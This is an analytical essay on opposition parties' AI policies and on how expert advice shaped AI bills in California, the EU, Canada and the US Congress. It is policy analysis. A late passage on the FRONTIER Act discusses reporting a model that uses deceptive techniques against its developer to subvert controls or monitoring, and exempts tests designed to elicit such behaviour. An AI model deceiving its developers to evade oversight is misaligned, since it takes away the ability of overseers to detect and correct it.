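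In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, set up a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. Its co-chairs include Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree and had helped lead the House's bipartisan task force, and Josh Gottheimer, a moderate from New Jersey. Jeffries asked them to build the party's expertise during 2026 by meeting companies, other interested groups and House committees. The announcement described this process but left policy decisions for later. After the security incidents of 2026, members signed letters, which do not need an agreed party position.

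In October 2025 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, published a report by the minority staff of the Senate health and labour committee. It estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs, more than half the total, within ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT to judge how far AI could take over the tasks in each occupation. This is a quick way to compare occupations, but it forecasts job losses poorly because employers also consider costs, laws and what their customers want. Sanders proposed a 32-hour working week and a tax on automation. The report focused on workers and had no plan for dangerous models.

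The month before, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona published a plan for an "AI Horizon Fund". AI companies would pay into it, and the money would support workers and infrastructure. It is one of the few opposition proposals on AI that includes a source of funding.

In September 2025 Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley introduced the most detailed proposal on severe risk, a bill to create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced models would have to submit them before release, and the department would look for risks including loss of control and use in weapons. A company that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The June draft on frontier AI in the House also has one author from each party. Like the bill to revive OTA, the Blumenthal–Hawley bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends.

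Democrats probably wrote more detailed AI policy with Republicans than in their own party documents because a bill can pass only if the majority allows it, so a member who wants a law has to agree on definitions with a Republican. A party document has to keep the party united, and Democrats disagree about AI, with some close to the industry and others close to the unions. Technology investors' super PACs also gave candidates in close races a reason to avoid specifics. Expertise cannot explain much of the difference, because all of these members had access to the same congressional researchers and legal drafters.

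### Australia and Canada

The Australian Coalition, an alliance of the Liberal and National parties, has had AI in its shadow ministers' portfolios while in opposition, which gives journalists and companies a contact but does not amount to a policy. In a 2024 Senate inquiry into AI, the majority wanted a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the economy. The Coalition's senators dissented, putting threats to national security, cyber security and democratic institutions first and warning that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. They took severe risks more seriously than New Zealand Labour did in its plan, but did not propose a body to deal with them.

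Canadian opposition parties did some of their best work on AI while scrutinizing a government bill. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, left the definition of a "high-impact" system to later regulations and would have made the AI commissioner an official in the minister's department. In 2023 the minister promised major amendments, and opposition members of the industry committee pressed him for the text, which he supplied that November. The opposition parties together had a majority on the committee, so he could not ignore them.

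The Conservatives also offered an alternative on online harms. Michelle Rempel Garner's 2024 bill would have criminalised intimate deepfakes and put duties on platforms to protect children, without creating the digital safety commission that the government wanted. The bill addressed specific failures, and the Conservatives had a reason for refusing a new body, but it did not cover frontier AI. A national strategy, such as the one the Canadian government published in June 2026, is harder to oppose in this way because it has no clauses to amend.

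### Lack of expertise or lack of incentive

| Policy | Specific failure | Body, powers and budget | Frontier AI | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle's plan, UK, February 2024 | Testing was voluntary | Safety institute would use the results; no budget | Yes | Little |
| UK Labour manifesto, June 2024 | Regulators ill-equipped in general | Regulatory Innovation Office, to speed up approvals | One sentence | None on AI |
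| New Zealand Labour's plan, 2026 | Several, including automated welfare decisions | Office with few powers, regulator with undefined ones; no costs | No | None |
| Sanders's staff report, US, 2025 | Weak protection for workers | Taxes and labour laws, no AI regulator | No | Many sources, but a weak main estimate |
| Blumenthal–Hawley bill, US, 2025 | No compulsory federal testing | Energy Department, with large fines | Yes | Not usual in a bill |
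| Coalition senators' dissent, Australia, 2024 | Risk of excessive regulation | None | Security threats in general | The inquiry's evidence |

Both explanations apply, but to different parts of these policies. Lack of expertise best explains the missing evidence and the borrowed ideas. A party with one or two technology advisers can copy an Office of AI from Australia in eight weeks, but it cannot work out how many inspectors the office would need. However, a web search would have turned up the Irish electricity figure, so parties sometimes also leave out evidence because they don't much expect voters or journalists to ask for it.

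Lack of incentive explains more of the vagueness on frontier AI. New Zealand Labour could write four precise conditions for data centres because voters worry about power bills, and every other major party was talking about them too. UK Labour dropped detail that it already had. Parties also have a good reason to be vague, since rules written in opposition may be out of date by the time the party takes office. New Zealand Labour wrote that "getting the detailed settings right will take time and proper consultation". That explains leaving a computing threshold out of a manifesto, but not leaving out who would enforce the rules, with what powers and at roughly what cost, since none of those depends much on the latest model.

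A journalist or campaigner can often find out why a spokesperson hasn't published a policy by asking a narrow question, such as what would happen to a company that refused to hand over its test results. Kyle had an answer in February 2024. A spokesperson who has never thought about the question needs an adviser, while one who has an answer but won't publish it needs a reason to do so.

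## When has expertise changed an AI bill?

Legislatures publish most versions of a bill, so anyone can see which clauses changed and when. It is harder to tell who supplied the knowledge behind a change, or whether lawmakers would have made it anyway to win votes, calm an industry or satisfy a governor or minister. There is enough evidence to attempt an answer for bills in California, the EU, Canada and the US Congress.

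Here, a change improved a bill if it clarified what companies had to do, gave someone the means to enforce the rule, or fit how developers build and test models. A stricter bill is not always better by this standard.

### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful models take precautions against disasters such as AI-assisted weapons attacks. Outside groups can formally sponsor bills in California, and one of SB 1047's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk.

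Some of the bill's early text did not fit how developers work. It exempted developers from most of the duties if they determined, before training a model, that it would not have hazardous capabilities, although nobody can reliably predict that. It also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which is impossible for companies that publish their models for anyone to copy. After technical critics objected, Wiener dropped the exemption and limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. These changes made the bill clearer and kept its purpose. Expert criticism is the best explanation for them, though some companies had also lobbied for the change to the shutdown duty.

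The August 2024 amendments are harder to judge. Anthropic had sent Wiener a list of objections in July, and he accepted many of them. He dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts know well. The duty became clearer, but the attorney general could no longer seek penalties from a careless company before its model caused harm or an imminent threat. Anthropic knew a lot about testing models, but it also had an interest in lighter enforcement.

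The legislature passed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He then sought advice from an expert working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Li had publicly opposed the bill. In its final report, in June 2025, the group took no position on any particular bill.

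| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Publish and follow one; take reasonable care to prevent disasters | Supported more transparency | Publish and follow one; no duty of care |
| Shutdown | Required for copies the developer controls | No recommendation | Not included |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Supported outside evaluation | No audits; companies describe any use of outsiders |
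| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Supported a reporting system | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Supported protection, possibly beyond lawbreaking | Protected when they report catastrophic dangers |
| Who is covered | Models above a computing and a cost threshold | Wary of thresholds based on a company's size | Computing threshold, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |

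Before the group published its draft in March 2025, Wiener's new bill, SB 53, protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster but had no rules on safety plans. He added those in July, three weeks after the final report, and said he had based them on it, which the dates support. But SB 1047 had already included safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, so the experts contributed few new ideas. Instead, they identified the parts of the old bill that the governor could accept.

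Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain why he signed SB 53 exactly a year later, since SB 53 also covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. SB 53 left out the duty of care and the shutdown rule, which the industry had fought, and those differences probably mattered more.

The working group had the least influence on audits. Its report supported outside evaluation, and the July version of Wiener's bill would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, but he removed the requirement in September, shortly before the final votes.

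SB 53 clearly states what companies must publish but gives the state little power over its quality. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, notes that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors.

### The European Parliament and foundation models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by use, so it barely covered models with no single purpose. National governments started drafting rules on general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Members of the European Parliament had proposed more than 3,000 amendments by then, but they wrote their main rules for these models in the months after its release.

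Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led the Parliament's work. Tudorache had chaired a special committee on AI that heard from experts for about 18 months. Much of the drafting fell to a few aides, including Dan Nechita, who ran Tudorache's office, and Kai Zenner, who advised the German conservative Axel Voss. Outsiders also helped. Researchers at Stanford had coined the term "foundation model" in 2021, and the MEPs adapted their definition. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, had lobbied since 2021 to have general-purpose systems covered. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group more concerned with present harms, published a similar appeal that more than 50 experts signed.

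Companies pushed in the opposite direction. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 not to automatically classify general-purpose systems as high-risk.

The Parliament adopted its text that month by 499 votes to 28. It would have required every developer of a foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks "with the involvement of independent experts", test the model extensively, enter it in a public database and publish a summary of any copyrighted training data. These duties were binding, but they were the same for large companies and small laboratories. Stanford researchers then graded ten leading developers against the draft, and the highest score was 36 out of 48.

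That autumn France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The French company Mistral had lobbied against the rules with help from Cédric O, a shareholder and former French digital minister. The Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding duties, and the two sides reached a compromise in December 2023.

Under the final Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, with lighter rules for open models. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for severe dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the Commission can change that number or designate a model for other reasons. The final Act dropped the requirement to involve independent experts, though a voluntary code of practice restored a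 weaker version in 2025.

The final version fits the technology better than the Parliament's text because it puts the heaviest duties on the models most likely to be dangerous. The Commission and the governments did much to shape the two levels of duties, so the Parliament cannot take most of the credit for that improvement. The Parliament did ensure that the Act included binding duties, mainly because the Act needed its consent. Its technical advisers gave the negotiators something specific to defend, and ChatGPT gave them a reason to defend it that voters could understand.

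### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Canadian government introduced its AI bill in June 2022 as the last part of a larger privacy bill, without first holding a public consultation. The bill did not define "high-impact" systems, so a company could not tell from the text whether it had any duties.

Officials published a longer explanation of the bill in March 2023, and the House of Commons industry committee began hearings that September. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, did not supply his promised amendments until late November, so witnesses spent two months criticising clauses that he already planned to replace. His department counted more than 300 meetings about the bill, most with businesses, but held them after introducing it.

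The amendments were a clear improvement. They listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring, health care and policing, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. They also followed the EU's approach more closely, which suited companies that worked in both markets. Academics and civil society groups had criticized the missing definitions from the start, so expert criticism deserves a good share of the credit, along with the opposition's majority on the committee.

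None of this became law. The committee started voting on the privacy part of the bill in spring 2024, got stuck on whether to create a tribunal for privacy cases, and had not reached the AI part when the bill died with Parliament's prorogation in January 2025. The privacy dispute, a minority government and a late start explain the bill's failure better than any fault in the final AI clauses. But the thin first draft contributed to the delay, because the government spent more than a year repairing it.

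### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat and former technology executive, published their 269-page draft bill on 4 June 2026. It covered school lessons, layoffs and cyber security as well as frontier models. Bullock reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had motivated her to support the bill.

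Both sponsors had served on the House AI task force. Much of their draft reused other people's work. Bullock found that some of the transparency clauses came almost word for word from SB 53. The draft would also license private "independent verification organisations" to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, writes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that she and colleagues at Fathom, a non-profit, developed that model a decade ago.

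The sponsors of the Great American AI Act published a discussion draft to collect comments from experts and the public, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)), and groups representing industry, civil society and labour also objected (the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)).

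Bullock, who works on AI law, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI but thought Congress should not pass it unchanged. He objected mainly to its three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. No existing federal law uses that phrase, so nobody could predict how many state laws the courts would strike down. He suggested that federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replace only state rules on the same subjects. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the laws in California, New York and Illinois and listed where it was weaker or different.

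On 23 July the sponsors and four colleagues introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the June version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, with the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Subject | June draft | July bill | Who had raised the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Future of Privacy Forum |
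| A model that deceives its developer | Not listed as an incident | Listed, outside tests designed to provoke it | Future of Privacy Forum |
| Ownership details | No filing | Yearly filing by large developers | Future of Privacy Forum |
| State laws | Bars laws on model development for three years | Bars new duties on three subjects, with no end date | Bullock and many others |
| Emergency orders | None | Commerce secretary can suspend a model | Bullock wanted stronger federal powers |
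| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report lawbreaking | No section | Bullock wanted wider protection |
| Funding | $100 million a year for the federal testing centre | No sum | Not a main criticism |

The July bill also limited "catastrophic risk" to harm from a single incident and removed a revenue test that would have excused small developers of frontier models from the basic duties. Both changes followed the state laws in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, attributed the better text to "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The timing fits his account but does not prove it, because staff could have made the same comparison themselves.

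The clause on deception reflects technical knowledge. It requires developers to report a model "using deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", but exempts any "evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". To find weaknesses, developers often try to get their models to deceive them, and without the exemption a successful safety test could count as a reportable incident. The wording is nearly identical to SB 53's.

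The emergency powers probably owe more to events than to expertise. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone. Bullock complained that officials had improvised with powers that Congress never designed for AI, and that the company had no proper hearing. The July bill would let the secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", but the first order would lapse within 45 days and the company could demand a hearing. Committees in both chambers would receive a copy of each order and any technical assessment within three days. Neither the president nor any department could use other powers to restrict a model on the same ground.

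The compromise on state laws needed both experts and votes. Bullock predicted that most of the AI safety community would drop its opposition if the bill replaced only the matching state rules, which gave the sponsors both a reason to compromise and a model to copy. But the new wording bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, and a court might have to decide whether a law already in force, such as SB 53, counts as new.

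Other parts of the bill are still weak. A verifier could tell one of the largest developers that its safeguards were inadequate, and the company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do. The bill does not itself require the company to follow the verifier's recommendations, though later regulations might. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix inadequate safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. Its criticism deserves some weight because it has promoted the verifier model from the start.

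Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hadfield admits that researchers still can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. She argues, plausibly, that paying verifiers will build the missing science, but the bill would make companies depend on verifiers' judgments before that science exists. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the July bill sets no specific budget for the work.

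Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. Companies in the tier below would hire an ordinary auditor once a year. Bullock warned about this arrangement in Illinois because auditors may compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The July bill bars financial ties and payment that depends on the result, but an auditor could still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again.

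Obernolte and Trahan sit on the House committee that handles technology, but neither has a leadership role there (IAPP's *A view from DC*), and the White House has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two committees in July. By then, 11 other or related AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)). The FRONTIER Act faces the same January 2027 deadline as the bill to revive OTA.

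### Expertise against the rival explanations

The best evidence of expert influence is a change that powerful interests opposed, because lobbying cannot explain it. Few of the experts' ideas meet that standard. California dropped audits although the governor's advisers supported outside evaluation, and EU negotiators dropped the Parliament's requirement for independent experts. The EU's binding duties survived opposition from companies and three large governments, but the Parliament's power to reject the Act probably mattered more than its technical knowledge. Ideas rejected in one place can still succeed in another, and Illinois has now adopted the yearly audits that California dropped.

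Expertise better explains small technical clauses. No voter asked for an exemption for deliberate tests of deception, and a lawmaker without technical advice would be unlikely to notice that the rule needed one. The same is true of the correction to SB 1047's unworkable exemption for models nobody had trained yet. Companies also benefited from these corrections, so lawmakers had little reason to resist them.

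Legislatures spread this kind of knowledge with little effort when they copy one another's definitions. The European Parliament defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. California used almost the same definition in SB 53, and so did the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. A few Stanford researchers therefore influenced the central definition in three legislatures, though two of those legislatures may never have consulted them.

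Bills also copy mistakes and old numbers from earlier policies. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all kept it, although such thresholds become outdated quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the number but not lower it. If a developer built a dangerous model with less computing power, officials could not extend the rules to cover it, even though the bill tells them to set the threshold so that it includes dangerous models. The EU's threshold is better because the Commission can move it in either direction.

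Advice also did more when it came before lawmakers had committed to a text. Wiener waited for the working group before he wrote SB 53's main rules, and Obernolte and Trahan left seven weeks between their draft and their bill, but Champagne asked for advice on his bill's contents after he had introduced it. However, sponsors who ask early may already be more willing to change their minds, and both Wiener and the House pair needed to win over critics who had damaged an earlier version.
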